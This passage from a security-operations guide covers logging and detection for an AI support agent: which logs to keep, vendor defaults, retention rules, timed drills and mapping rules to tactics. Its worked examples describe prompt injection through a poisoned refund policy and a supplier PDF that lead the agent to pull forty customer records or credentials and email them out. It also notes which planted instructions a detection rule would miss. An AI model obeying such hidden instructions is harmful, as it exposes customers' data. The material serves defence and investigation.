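| Guardrail | The result of each check | Session identifier, text checked, rule that matched, decision | Initial access, persistence, credential access |
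| Retrieval store | Searches and changes to documents | Session identifier, search text, document and version, author of the last change | Persistence, credential access |
| Model gateway or vendor API | Prompts, outputs and changes to settings | Session identifier, model version, prompt, output, author of any settings change | All five observable rows |
| Tool calls | Each function the agent runs | Session identifier, tool name, arguments, result | Credential access, exfiltration |
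| Database and mail system | Queries, and messages in and out | Time, agent identity, session identifier, rows returned, every recipient | Initial access, exfiltration |
| Host and network | Programs that run on the agent's server and the connections they make | Time, program, account, destination | Defense impairment, and exfiltration by routes other than email |

The user and the agent need separate fields because an investigator has to know both who asked for something and which agent did it. The database log normally contains only the agent's account, while the mail log contains the customer's address.

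The guardrail should log what it allows as well as what it blocks. Otherwise, when an attack gets through, nobody can tell whether the guardrail checked the email and missed the attack or never ran. Each log entry should also identify the text the guardrail checked. If it checks only incoming mail, a clean result doesn't rule out instructions hidden in the refund policy.

For retrieved documents, the log needs the version that the agent read, not just the name. Someone may correct the poisoned refund policy before the investigation starts, and an analyst who opens it by name will then find a harmless document.

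Tool calls and the mail system have separate entries because their records can differ. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes an incident in which a compromised tool server blind-copied outgoing emails to an attacker for an extended period. A mail log that lists every recipient would show the attacker's address, but a log of the agent's requests to the tool might not.

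### Organisations that train models

Some organisations, unlike the support agent's company, train their own model or train an existing one further on their own examples (fine-tuning). They should add two log sources.

The training pipeline's log should record who started each run, which versions of the code and data it used, and who changed the data. These records could reveal Training Data Poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data. The log for weight storage should record each account that reads, copies or replaces the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. This log could reveal that someone stole the model or swapped it for an altered one.

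Chu proposes an inventory of an agent's components that includes the model version, the source of its fine-tuning data and a hash of its weights. If the hash of the weights in use differs from the hash taken after training, someone has changed them. Customers of a closed model can't make that comparison because the vendor keeps the weights. Chu suggests that the vendor could instead issue a certificate tying the model's name to a specific version, though customers would have to trust the vendor.

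The inventory also includes a hash of the agent's standing instructions. Without training anything, the support agent's team can use the hash to check whether someone has quietly raised the refund limit.

### What administrative and content logs each miss

An investigator may need more than one kind of log to learn both who used a model and what they asked it. On Google's model platform, for example, the audit logs record the caller's account and network address but not the prompt or reply, according to Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs*. The full prompt and reply are in the platform's request-response logs, which omit the caller's account and address.

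If the SOC had only the audit logs, it would see the support agent's account calling the model as usual on the day of a theft. An analyst could read the hidden instruction in the request-response logs, but couldn't tell from those logs alone whether the request came from the agent's server or from someone who had stolen its login.

Crone gives an example close to the credential access row. An employee uploads a supplier's PDF to an AI assistant that can search internal systems. The PDF contains a hidden instruction for the assistant to look for credentials and summarise what it finds. An administrative log would show only a normal upload and search, but a content log would show an instruction the employee never typed, followed by a search unrelated to the employee's request.

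Content logs are much less useful for the defense impairment row. If an intruder switches off the gateway's content log, the entries stop without showing who was responsible. The evidence appears in the administrative logs as a login followed by a settings change. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI audit logging information* says customers can't disable the log that records configuration changes. Switching off content logging on that platform should therefore leave a record, which the team can confirm by switching it off once and checking that log.

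Administrative logs can also fail to identify the caller. When an application uses a standard API key, a password-like code for software, Google Cloud attributes every request made with that key to a single service account. If the support agent shared its key with two other agents, the log would not separate them by account, so each agent should have its own account. Requests made with Google's "express mode" keys produce no audit logs that the customer can see.

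### Joining the records

An attack on the support agent leaves traces in several logs, and an investigator has to work out which entries belong together. The simplest solution is for the application to create a session identifier when an email arrives and attach it to every later step. In this example, an attacker has already hidden instructions in version 12 of the refund policy, and the customer who writes in is innocent.

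| Time | Log | Entry for session 7f3a |
|---|---|---|
| 14:03:10 | Application | A customer asks about a late refund |
| 14:03:12 | Retrieval store | The agent reads the refund policy, version 12 |
| 14:03:13 | Model gateway | The prompt contains the hidden instructions, and the model requests tool call c1 |
| 14:03:15 | Tool calls | c1 queries the customer database for 40 records |
| 14:03:16 | Database | The query returns 40 rows |
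| 14:03:19 | Model gateway | The prompt contains the 40 records, and the model requests tool call c2 |
| 14:03:21 | Tool calls | c2 sends an email to an address that is not the customer's |

An analyst who starts from the forty rows can follow the identifier back to the refund policy, then search the retrieval log for version 12 to find every other session that read the same instructions. The search matters because, as Chu points out, an attacker can plant instructions weeks before an agent acts on them.

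Timestamps are a poor substitute. Suppose the day's 800 emails arrive at random over eight hours and the agent takes twenty seconds to answer each one, working on several at once if necessary (all illustrative). On average, the agent has 800 × 20 ÷ 28,800, or about 0.56, emails in progress at any moment. The chance that at least one other email is in progress when a particular query runs is then

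1 − e^(−0.56)

or about 43%. In those cases the time alone would leave the analyst with at least two emails to choose between.

The application should generate the session identifier, because an attacker could instruct the model to write a false one. Some systems already have a field for it, such as the optional field for caller-supplied labels in AWS's log of model calls. If the database has no suitable field, the tool-call log can store the session identifier beside the database's own number for the query.

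### Default settings

The large cloud providers generally record administrative activity by default, but they record prompts and replies only if the customer turns this on.

Amazon Bedrock, a service for running models, has an invocation log that records the caller's identity, the model, the prompt and the reply in one entry, which makes it more convenient than Google's separate logs. The log is off by default, according to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*, though Bhatnagar calls invocation logging a best practice in *Configure model invocation logging in Amazon Bedrock by using AWS CloudFormation*.

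The record can be incomplete even with logging switched on. The setting applies to one AWS region, so if the support agent moves to another region during an outage, the team needs logging there too. The log also omits calls made through bedrock-mantle, an alternative address for the service, so a developer could accidentally end the record by changing one line of the application's settings.

On Google's platform, the customer has to enable the audit logs of individual model calls. Google Cloud's *Log and share requests and responses* says that request-response logging is also off until someone configures it. Even then, Google Cloud doesn't log a request and response that together exceed 10 MB, so an attacker who could get a large enough attachment into the prompt might keep the whole exchange out of the log. For Google's Gemini models, the log's model version field often contains only "default".

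For certain advanced models, Google can also send prompts and replies to the model's maker, whose safety staff check them for abuse. Google can do this even if the customer hasn't enabled its own request-response log, so a vendor may hold a record that its customer lacks.

Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models, automatically collects an activity log and basic performance figures, according to Microsoft's community site. Microsoft's *Enable diagnostic logging for Azure AI services* explains that customers have to add a setting and select the more detailed logs to get them. One of these logs is called RequestResponse, but Elastic's *Azure OpenAI Integration* says the service's built-in logs leave out the inputs and outputs.

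The customer has to put Microsoft's API Management in front of the model to record the text. Journey of the Geek's *Generative AI in Azure for the Generalist* describes enabling API Management's prompt log in the general settings and then again for the specific API. A team on Azure should send a distinctive test sentence through its agent and look for it in the log, because cloud services change and much of this account comes from outside Microsoft.

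Products for employees follow a similar pattern. Gemini Enterprise, Google's workplace assistant, logs administrative activity by default, but IT Brief UK reports that customers must separately turn on logging for user activity and for prompts and replies. Anthropic offers compliance records for Claude Enterprise, the version of Claude for organisations. Crone wrote in August 2026 that Expel was using them to collect prompts, tool use and administrative activity. Her example concerns an employee's workspace, so the support agent's team shouldn't assume these records cover an agent that calls a model through an API.

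Running a model on the company's own machines doesn't guarantee complete, searchable logs either. In *Using Splunk to Develop Local LLM MCP Mitre Atlas Detections*, Soto tested Ollama, a program for running models locally. Its logs were plain text with no fixed fields and usually contained no prompts. He had to install a particular version to get the prompts, and had to write scripts to make the logs reliably searchable.

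A company that builds its own agent can also make the application produce the records. The open project OpenTelemetry sets common formats for the data that software produces about its own operation. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* gives standard names to the fields for model calls, retrieval and tool calls. These fields include a tool-call identifier and a conversation identifier, which the application should record when it has one. Separate fields record the model the application requested and the one that produced the response, which helps when a vendor updates a model without changing its name.

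By default, the conventions do not capture prompts, outputs, standing instructions, retrieved documents, or the arguments and results of tool calls. These fields are optional, and the developer must choose to record them. With only the default fields, the log could show that the support agent had used the database tool, but not that the agent had asked for forty customers.

Even the optional field for retrieved documents requires only an identifier and a relevance score, so the team would have to add the version. The conventions may also change. Wang (2026) notes in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that they were still in development and had no official release as of 21 August.

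Beside each log source in the matrix, the team should write the setting it found and the date it checked. For example, "Model gateway, full prompts, checked 5 October" is more useful than "model gateway" alone.

### A minimal record for each step

Chu argues that existing agent software logs tool calls too inconsistently for anyone to reconstruct what an agent did, and proposes a minimum set of fields to record for each step the agent takes.

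| Part of the record | Fields |
|---|---|
| Sequence | Trace and session identifiers, the step's number and the step that led to it |
| Responsibility | The developer, operator, user and agent, and a hash of the agent's configuration |
| Context | A hash of the full prompt, the memory entries the agent read, and the tool outputs it used, each output with a label for how far to trust it |
| Action | The type of action, a hash of its contents, how reversible it is, and who authorised that type of action |
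| Reasoning (optional) | A hash of the model's written reasoning, and whether the caller could see it |
| Integrity | A signature or similar proof that nobody has altered the record |

The trust labels and the reversibility field would let an analyst look first at sessions where the agent took an irreversible step, such as sending an email, after using text from an untrusted source. Linking each step to the previous one also helps with attacks like the theft of forty records, where the agent has permission for every action.

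Chu presents the list as a proposal and hasn't validated it. The list has no field for a guardrail's decision and no separate field for the time of each step, so the support agent's team would need to add both. It also relies heavily on hashes. A hash can confirm that a saved prompt is the one the model received, but nobody can read a hidden instruction in a hash or search it for suspicious wording, so the team would still need to keep the text somewhere, at least for a while.

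### The case against keeping the text

There are good reasons not to record content. Customers write to the support agent about their addresses, payments and sometimes their health, and a content log gathers all of that in one place. If an attacker gets the agent to search company documents for passwords, the log will also contain every password the agent found, and anyone who breaks into the log can take them. OpenTelemetry advises software makers to leave content out by default because it is often sensitive and large. It also mentions storage costs, legal requirements and the need to control access to users' data separately from access to operational data.

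Storage cost is a weak objection to recording the text of every model call in a system as small as the support agent. If each email leads to three model calls and each call produces 20 KB of text (illustrative figures), 800 emails a day produce 48 MB, or about 17.5 GB a year. An ordinary laptop could hold several years of that. At ten million emails a day, the system would produce 600 GB a day, and storage cost would become a serious objection.

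Google lets customers reduce logging costs by recording only a fraction of requests. A sample may be enough to measure the quality of replies, but it is a bad choice for security. If the log keeps a random 10% of requests, an instruction hidden in a single request has a 90% chance of leaving no record of its wording.

The privacy objection is harder to answer. One option is redaction, where software removes names, card numbers and passwords before storing the text. The software can replace each customer's name with a consistent label, such as "customer 17", so an analyst can still tell that one response named forty customers. But redaction can miss a password in an unusual format, and it can also remove evidence. Cutting long messages short is particularly risky because an attacker can put instructions at the end of an email.

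The company can also restrict who reads the text. For live systems where volume or sensitive data is a concern, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately and putting only a reference to it in the main log. Analysts could then work with times, tool names and row counts, and open the text only when an alert calls for it. Prowler, a tool that checks cloud settings, recommends encrypting the logs and giving each person only the access their job requires. The company should also log who opens the text, because a curious employee could misuse it as easily as an intruder could.

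The remaining option is to delete the full text early and keep its metadata for longer. For example, the support agent's company might keep text for thirty days and metadata for a year, though whether those periods are long enough depends on how late it tends to discover incidents. The metadata would include session identifiers, document versions, tool names, row counts and guardrail decisions, but not tool arguments, because they can contain personal data.

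Some companies may still decide that certain conversations are too sensitive to record. That can be reasonable, but the initial access and persistence rows of the matrix should then state that no log would show the wording of an attack.

Deleting text early also makes the document store more important. Six months after session 7f3a, the metadata would still show that the agent read version 12 of the refund policy and then retrieved forty records. An analyst could read the instructions in version 12 only if the document store had kept a copy.

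## Testing whether the logs can be searched during an incident

Once the team has listed the log sources, it can fill in the "queryable" column of the matrix. Even a complete log may not be queryable if, for example, the only person with access is on holiday. The team can test this by asking someone on duty to answer a question from the log and timing how long it takes.

### What responders use stored logs for

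Suppose a detection rule raises an alert because one of the support agent's queries returned forty customer records. The analyst can't tell from the database log whether this was an attack, because a wholesaler asking about its forty branch accounts would produce the same forty rows. The customer's email would probably show which it was, but if retrieving the text takes two days, the analyst has to guess whether to suspend the agent.

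If the alert came from an attack, the analyst needs to know how far the attack went. The alert covers one session, but the same attacker may have taken a few records at a time in twenty others. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used its logs to reconstruct about 17,600 actions by AI agents that broke into its systems in July 2026, according to Help Net Security's *A hollowed out data layer is making CISOs fly blind*.

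Stored logs can also reveal attacks that no rule caught, because a rule tests only for what its author anticipated. When the SOC learns of a new attack technique, it can search old emails for earlier uses of it. FedScoop's *Shared cyber services turn recent OMB memo into cyber advantage* gives this as one reason to keep a year of logs.

However, a SIEM can detect an attack without storing any events, by testing each one as it arrives, raising an alert if needed and then discarding the event. If an analyst sees the alert in time to act, that meets the definition of detection, so a team could reasonably object to paying for storage as well. For some rows of the matrix, a live rule may even be the most valuable tool the team has. For example, an alert on any reply containing two customers' details needs no history, and the analyst who receives it can suspend the agent at once.

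The company can copy the whole session into the alert, which would help the analyst confirm the attack. But without searchable logs, nobody could find the earlier sessions in which the attacker stayed below the rule's threshold, or tell the affected customers what they had lost. The team also couldn't test new rules on past events, so they would have to put each one into service without knowing how many false alarms it would have raised last month.

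### Who could see the Storm-0558 intrusion

A 2023 espionage case shows how much can depend on access to one log. Storm-0558 is Microsoft's name for a hacking group that investigators link to the Chinese government. In May and June of that year, the group read email belonging to 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). It had obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys and used it to forge tokens, the digital passes that show a user has logged in, so Microsoft's email service treated the intruders as genuine users.

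The US State Department was the first victim to notice. Its SOC saw odd access to its mail systems on 15 June, and the next day a detection rule its staff had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", raised several alerts. The rule checked MailItemsAccessed, a log of access to mailboxes. Microsoft supplied that log only to customers who paid for a premium service, as the State Department did, so an organisation on a cheaper licence couldn't have run the rule.

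The activity could have been normal, and the rule had raised false alarms before, so the alerts alone did not prove an intrusion. The department's staff investigated over a holiday weekend and by 19 June had found that the group had accessed six accounts. They found six more by 24 June and later identified another from a server that investigators had seized. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

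Most other victims depended on Microsoft to tell them they had been compromised, because only Microsoft could identify them. Microsoft gave 15 May as the start of the intrusion, but the Board heard that it may have started earlier, because the standard practice was to keep logs for 30 days. When the Board finished its review in March 2024, Microsoft still didn't know how the group had got the key.

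The Board recommended that cloud providers include basic audit logs in their services at no extra charge. In February 2024, shortly before the review came out, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) announced that Microsoft would turn on the expanded logs for federal agencies at every licence level and raise the default retention period from 90 days to 180. That gap has narrowed, but the support agent's team should still check which of its logs depend on its licence.

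### How a log can fail

Problems other than licensing can keep an analyst from accessing a log, and the team can check for most of them in a few minutes each.

| Failure | Example for the support agent | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Never forwarded | The backup server's logs stay on the backup server | Compare the servers that send logs with the servers in use |
| Missing a field | The tool-call log omits arguments, so nobody can see which customers the agent looked up | Make a known tool call and read the whole entry |
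| Delayed | The mail log reaches the SIEM in one batch each night | Send a test email and time its arrival in the SIEM |
| Expired | The company deletes prompts after 30 days and learns of a theft after 40 | Look for the oldest entry |
| In cold archive | Older retrieval records sit in cheap storage and take a day to restore | Restore one day's records and time it |
| Held by a vendor | The mail provider keeps the detailed log and takes three days to answer a request | Request a sample |
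| Readable only by an absent administrator | One engineer can open the document store's log | Ask the night shift to open it |
| No shared identifier | The database log has no session identifier | Trace one email from arrival to reply |
| Alterable by the system it watches | The gateway's administrator account can delete the gateway's log | Try to delete a test entry from that account |

The client's failure to send Mitropoulos the logs belongs in the first row, and the colleague's search for file hashes in proxy logs belongs in the second. Mitropoulos says the colleague's mistake happened because nobody had compared the contents of the proxy log with what the search required, not because the colleague was incompetent.

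To make that comparison routine, Mitropoulos recommends DeTT&CT, a free tool that rates each log source on five criteria: the share of devices that send logs, whether the fields are complete, how promptly and accurately events arrive, whether field names are consistent, and how long the organisation keeps the data. A team with 2,000 machines that receives logs from 50 should give itself a low rating on the first. The criteria would catch about half the failures in the table, but they don't cover whether the night shift can open the log or whether an intruder could erase it.

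Companies also create gaps by trying to save money. SIEM vendors often charge by data volume, so teams drop some sources or filter out some events. According to Help Net Security's article, they rarely know which detection rules this disables. It cites Picus's 2025 report, in which half of detection rule failures were traced to gaps in log collection. The Help Net Security article is an opinion piece that argues for using software to solve this problem, but a team can check by hand which rules a cut would disable before making it.

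An attacker can cause the same loss deliberately. *Building a Detection Foundation* (Perez, 2026) describes an attack by the ransomware group CACTUS, which the security company TrustedSec investigated. The victim relied on two products that watch individual computers for attacks, and the intruders disabled both. One method used a genuine, signed driver made to stop cheating in computer games. By the time TrustedSec arrived, the products' records were almost useless for working out what had happened.

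One of the victim's sites had also turned on detailed Windows logging on its domain controllers, the servers that handle logins. By luck, the attackers used one of those servers to distribute their tools. Its log recorded the source and file for each connection to its shared folders. From that one server, the investigators identified more than a hundred systems that the attackers had touched, and could tell which had received the ransomware and which had a tool for copying data out.

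Perez advises never depending on one source. For the support agent, the risk is depending on the gateway's content log alone. The company should copy each entry, as it arrives, to storage that the gateway's administrators can't change. It should also keep the database and mail logs under different accounts, so that an intruder who takes over the gateway can't erase every trace of a theft.

Perez also warns about identifiers that repeat. Windows gives each login session a number and later reuses it, so an analyst who lacks the record of a logout may blame one user for another's actions. The support agent's session identifiers could cause the same confusion if they were as short as 7f3a, because four hexadecimal characters allow only 65,536 combinations. If the application chose them at random, about five pairs of emails would share an identifier every day.

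### A timed drill

These checks examine one log at a time, but answering a real question usually requires several. In a timed drill, someone who knows the system writes a question and works out the answer beforehand. The person on duty then has to answer it from the logs, using only the access they have on an ordinary shift.

For the support agent's persistence row, the question could be "In which sessions did the agent read version 12 of the refund policy, and which tools did it call afterwards in each one?" If version 12 appeared three working days ago and the agent reads the policy for a quarter of the 800 daily emails, the right answer covers 600 sessions. These figures and the times below are illustrative.

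The team sets a one-hour limit for the search. It could restore version 11 immediately, without searching the logs, but it wouldn't know which customers to warn or whether the agent was still carrying out instructions it had already read. Suspending the agent to be safe would leave about 100 emails unanswered for every hour the search took.

| Step | First drill | Second drill, after repairs |
|---|---|---|
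| Getting access | 25 minutes, waiting for the one engineer who can open the retrieval log | 2 minutes, with the analyst's own read-only account |
| Searching for version 12 | 10 minutes | 5 minutes, with a saved search |
| Joining the sessions to their tool calls | 25 sessions in the remaining 25 minutes, matched by hand | 8 minutes, with one query on the session identifier |
| Checking the result | Not reached | 10 minutes |
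| Result | Failed at 60 minutes | Passed in 25 minutes |

At a minute per session, matching all 600 by hand would have taken ten hours. Giving the analyst access would have saved only 23 minutes, so adding the session identifier to the tool-call log was the more important fix. If the team hadn't timed each step separately, they might have blamed the absent engineer and looked no further.

The person who set the question also has to check the answer. An analyst who finds 580 of 600 sessions in twenty minutes has been quick but has missed 20 sessions, perhaps because they ran on a backup server that doesn't forward its logs.

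Each observable row needs its own question:

| Row | Drill question |
|---|---|
| Initial access | Which emails in the past month contained this sentence, and who sent them? |
| Persistence | Which sessions read this version of the document, and which tools did they then call? |
| Credential access | Which sessions retrieved a document containing a password, and who received the replies? |
| Exfiltration | Which addresses received more than one customer's details last week? |
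| Defense impairment | Who last changed the gateway's logging settings, and which sessions have no recorded text as a result? |

Five drills with a one-hour limit each take at most five hours of an analyst's time, so even a small team can repeat them after any large change to the gateway or the SIEM. The team should run at least one drill at night or at a weekend, and another on events old enough to be in the archive, with a longer limit agreed in advance. In the matrix, "yes, 25 minutes, 9 October" is a more useful entry than "yes". A row that fails its drill can't receive a high detection score later.

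A drill is easier than an incident in one respect, because the analyst starts with the right question. Passing a drill shows that analysts can find an answer in the logs once somebody thinks to ask the question. In the Storm-0558 case, Microsoft first assumed that the intruders had used ordinary methods, such as stolen passwords, and took ten days to discover that they were forging tokens.

The drill doesn't require all the logs to be in one place. In August 2026, CISA published the Logging Reference Architecture, a guide to log design for federal agencies. According to Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government*, the guide warns against making the SIEM the only permanent home for every record, because that becomes expensive and fragile as volume grows, and warns that central storage can make logs worse if it strips out detail or adds long delays. The support agent's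 team could keep full prompts in a separate store, as long as the analyst can reach them and join them to the other logs.

### Stating coverage as searches

The Western Australian government's *Baseline for Detection Coverage (MITRE ATT&CK)* includes searches of this kind in its definition of coverage and gives security teams a checklist of those they should be able to run. Teams should be able to search all emails for a subject line, sender's address or domain name, all email attachments for a file hash, and all user account logins for a network address.

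The team then works out how much of the organisation each search covers. If a search can reach the records of eight laptops out of ten, its coverage is 80%. The calculation applies to a stated period, normally 12 months, so a laptop with only one month of records shouldn't count. The checklist ranks the searches by how useful they are for the effort of setting them up, with logins and email at the top and network traffic further down.

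A figure like this is harder to inflate than a claim to "have email logs", because someone has to run the search. But it has no time limit, so a search that takes all night counts as much as one that takes a minute. The searches also cover ordinary computers and accounts, but the support agent's team can write its own, such as "find a sentence across all prompts" or "find a document version across all sessions", and count sessions instead of laptops. If the application log has 800 sessions for a day and the gateway log has text for 784 of them, that day's coverage is 98%, and someone should find out why the text for the other 16 is missing.

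### Noticing when a log goes silent

A search that worked in last month's drill may fail today because a log has stopped receiving events. A detection rule that receives no events raises no alerts, so the SOC can mistake a broken log for a lack of suspicious activity. The team needs a separate alert that fires when a log stops receiving events.

In the simplest version, the SIEM raises an alert when a source has sent nothing for longer than usual. Suppose the support agent's 800 emails arrive at random over eight hours, or about 16.7 every ten minutes. The chance of receiving none in a particular ten minutes is then

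e^(−16.7)

or about one in 18 million. A ten-minute silence during working hours almost certainly means that something has broken. At night it may mean only that nobody has written, so the team can have a program send a test email every fifteen minutes and check that it appears in each log.

That method won't help with a log that may go weeks without an entry, such as the record of changes to the gateway's settings. The team can instead make a harmless change once a week and confirm that the log recorded it.

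A log can also fail in part, and Western Australia's baseline includes ready-made queries to check for this. Some count how many different computers have sent a given type of event in the past seven days, and the email queries return the time of the latest entry. Others count only the entries in which an important field, such as the text of a typed command, isn't empty. The support agent's team should also count the entries that contain a prompt, because a software update could leave the gateway sending 800 entries a day with the prompt field empty.

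The alert should run on a system that the gateway's administrators don't control and go to the SOC as well as the engineers who fix the gateway. An engineer may treat a missing log as a fault and restart logging, but the missing log may be the first sign of the attack in the defense impairment row, where an intruder switches off the content log.

### Retention and reporting rules

Even a complete, searchable log may not go back far enough. Since 2021, American federal agencies have had two very different sets of rules on how long to keep logs. The first, the White House Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) memorandum *M-21-31*, set up a scale of logging maturity. It required agencies to keep designated priority logs in active storage for 12 months and then in cold storage for 18 more, according to Mondaq's *OMB Overhauls Federal Cyber Logging Requirements, Providing Clarity For Private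 Sector*. In December 2023, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that 20 of 23 agencies had missed the August 2023 deadline for the top level of the scale, according to Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026).

OMB withdrew M-21-31 on 22 May 2026 and replaced it with M-26-14, *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026). The new memorandum describes retaining "vast quantities of logging data without clear utility" as neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. Agencies must now keep logs searchable for at least six months and retrievable for at least a year after creation.

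OMB defines "searchable" data as ready for immediate use, so that detection rules can run on it without further preparation. "Retrievable" data needs at least one intermediate step, such as moving it out of an archive. OMB's "searchable" is close to "queryable" in the matrix, but it doesn't require that the person on duty has access or can join one log to another. CISA's guide comes closer. According to a passage quoted in Federal News Network's *CISA wants agencies to maximize ‘insight’ from cyber data logging* (2026), "retention alone is not enough if the right data cannot be searched" in the time that monitoring and investigation require.

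CyberScoop's *White House charts new course for federal agencies and cybersecurity logging* reported that at least one analyst feared the change would have harmful results. With shorter retention, an agency that discovers an intrusion after 13 months may have no logs of how it began, but the old rule did not protect agencies that failed to follow it.

The agencies' deadlines run from 20 August 2026, when CISA published its guide. Each agency must submit a logging plan by 18 November 2026 and reach the "Advanced" level of a new maturity scale by 6 July 2027. At that level, the required logs must be searchable and retrievable for at least 90% of the hardware and software in a system. Agencies report the percentage of their systems at each level. A system's overall level is that of its weakest element, so long retention can't compensate for poor coverage. If an agency knows or suspects that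 someone has broken in, it must give logs to CISA and the FBI on request.

Barmettler (2026), in *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started*, points out that the scale's Advanced level requires only three months of searchable logs, while the memorandum's minimum is still six, so an agency could reach the required level and break the rule. He also reports that CISA, in its guide, tells agencies to log the prompts, outputs and actions of their AI systems, with enough context to recognise attempts to get around guardrails. Barmettler's company sells assessments against these rules, but the difference between three and six months is clear in OMB's text.

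None of this binds the private company that runs the support agent. Mondaq suggests that private firms treat the memorandum as a benchmark, partly because NIST's guide to log management has had no meaningful update in two decades. By that benchmark, thirty days is too soon to delete prompts. The company might still delete them then for privacy, but it should record the reason in the matrix.

Other governments offer guidance instead of fixed periods. In August 2024, the Australian Signals Directorate, CISA, the FBI, the National Security Agency and international partners released a joint guide to event logging. CISA (2024) says the guide will help organisations define a baseline, and stresses the threat from attackers who use tools already on a system and whose activity is hard to distinguish from normal use. Under Western Australia's baseline, outside suppliers of security services should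 report their detection coverage every month and any incident within 24 hours.

The EU AI Act requires logs only for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that supply the systems and the organisations that use them to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed these duties, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, or from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027 for AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices. An agent that answers questions about invoices would probably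 not count as high-risk. Even for high-risk systems, the Act sets no limit on how long a search of the logs may take.

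## Matching existing alerts to tactics

The company probably has hundreds of detection rules already, many with an ATT&CK label. Sorting them into rows by label alone would make the "alert" column unreliable, because the label records only what the rule's author hoped to catch. To catch it, the rule's logic must test for it and the right data must reach the rule.

### From rule to row

The team starts by exporting every active rule and noting who receives its alerts. An export from the SIEM alone would be incomplete. Conifers, a security company, assessed 14,652 detections among its customers and found that only a minority were in the SIEM, according to Help Net Security's *Threat detection dashboards are masking security coverage gaps* (2026). Most alerts in analysts' queues came from rules that vendors had built into other products, such as email gateways and identity providers. For the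 support agent, the export should therefore include alerts from the guardrail and the mail system.

Someone then reads each rule's logic, ignoring its name and label, and writes a plain sentence describing the event that would make it fire. Customers can't see the logic of many built-in rules. The team should mark those "logic hidden" and not count them as coverage until a test has made them fire.

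Next, the team lists the log source and fields that each rule needs and confirms that they arrive. In *KQL Detection of the Week*, Hanley (2026) reviewed 22 rules for Microsoft's security products and found that more than half depended on a field or event type that a company's logs may not contain. When that data is missing, the rule fails without an error message.

To check whether a rule can fire, an analyst can search its log source for the past week without the rule's conditions, then count the events and how many have a value in each field the rule needs. If any of these counts is zero, the rule can't fire. If they all look normal, the analyst can create a harmless event that meets the conditions and see whether an alert appears.

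These checks are likely to find problems. Conifers, which has a commercial interest in the issue, judged that 47% of the detections in its average customer's systems needed attention, although a coverage dashboard showed them all as deployed. That figure includes duplicates and rules with too many false alarms, as well as rules that had faulty logic, lacked data or searched the wrong table, so the share that could never fire must be lower.

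Finally, the team assigns each rule to a row according to the behaviour it observes. In this illustrative export for the support agent, the labels are a poor guide:

| Rule | Label | What makes it fire | Row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen agent login | Credential access | The agent's account logs in from a new network address | Initial access, because the rule observes someone using a stolen login, not stealing it |
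| AI data theft | Exfiltration | One query returns more than 20 customer records | Collection, because the records have not yet left |
| Prompt injection | Initial access | The guardrail blocks an email | Initial access, but only for emails that the guardrail recognises |
| Gateway logging disabled | Defense impairment | The content log's setting changes to "off" | None until someone repairs the log, because the field for the new setting arrives empty |

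The rule on large queries can also help detect exfiltration, so the team can list it in that row with the note "only when a large query comes first". If a rule is hard to match to a tactic, the team can compare it with the Detection Strategies and Analytics that MITRE introduced in October 2025 to replace ATT&CK's older detection notes.

### A rule for hijacked tool calls

Suppose the company's document store includes product manuals from its suppliers, and an attacker has hidden instructions in one of them. The SOC has a rule called "Indirect prompt injection" for this kind of attack. It raises an alert when three things happen in the same session:

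1. The retrieval log shows that the agent read a document from outside the company.
2. The agent then made a tool call or searched the documents again.
3. That action was unrelated to the customer's request.

Someone has to define "unrelated" before software can test for it. The application could sort each email into a type, and the team could list the actions it expects for each type. For an "invoice question", those might be reading the sender's own account and replying to the sender. The rule would treat any other action as unrelated. Alternatively, a second language model could compare each action with the request. It would handle unusual requests better, but it would make its own mistakes, and an attacker might be able to influence the text it reads.

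The rule needs the session identifier, the time of each step, the document's origin, the type of request, and the tool's name and arguments. The arguments are essential for distinguishing normal queries to the customer database from queries about somebody else's account, which may be abnormal. OpenTelemetry doesn't record arguments by default, so the team would have to turn on the optional fields for them.

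The team can then go through the attacks it knows about and work out which would trigger an alert:

| Attack | Would the rule fire? |
|---|---|
| A supplier's manual tells the agent to search for passwords | Yes |
| A supplier's manual tells the agent to email forty customers' records to a stranger | Yes |
| A customer's email contains the same instruction | No, unless the agent also happens to read an outside document |
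| Someone hides the instruction in the refund policy | No, because the policy is the company's own document |
| A supplier's manual tells the agent to state a false refund limit | No, because replying to the customer is an expected action |

This rule belongs in the credential access and exfiltration rows, with a note that it covers only attacks that begin in an outside document. The team would have put it in the initial access row based on its name, but it would normally miss the attack described in that row.

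The team could widen the rule by dropping the condition about outside documents. The rule would then also catch hidden instructions in emails and in the refund policy, provided they lead to an unexpected action, but it would raise more false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of ordinary sessions involve an outside document, 2% include an unexpected action, and the two are independent. The original rule would raise 800 × 0.10 × 0.02 = 1.6 false alarms a day, and the wider one would raise 800 × 0.02 = 16. At five minutes each, those 16 would take an analyst 80 minutes a day, which may be worth it for the added coverage.

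### Why a technique label is not coverage

Commercial rules have the same problem with labels. In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, Virkud, Inam and colleagues studied the rules that Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic supplied for detecting attacks on individual computers. They collected the rules in October 2022, so their figures are for four-year-old versions of the products.

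According to their labels, the three products covered 55%, 52% and 48% of the 191 techniques then in ATT&CK. Their coverage looked almost complete when measured by tactic, because each covered 13 or 14 of the 14 tactics. Resource development, for example, counted as covered in two of the products, although all three together had rules for only two of its seven techniques.

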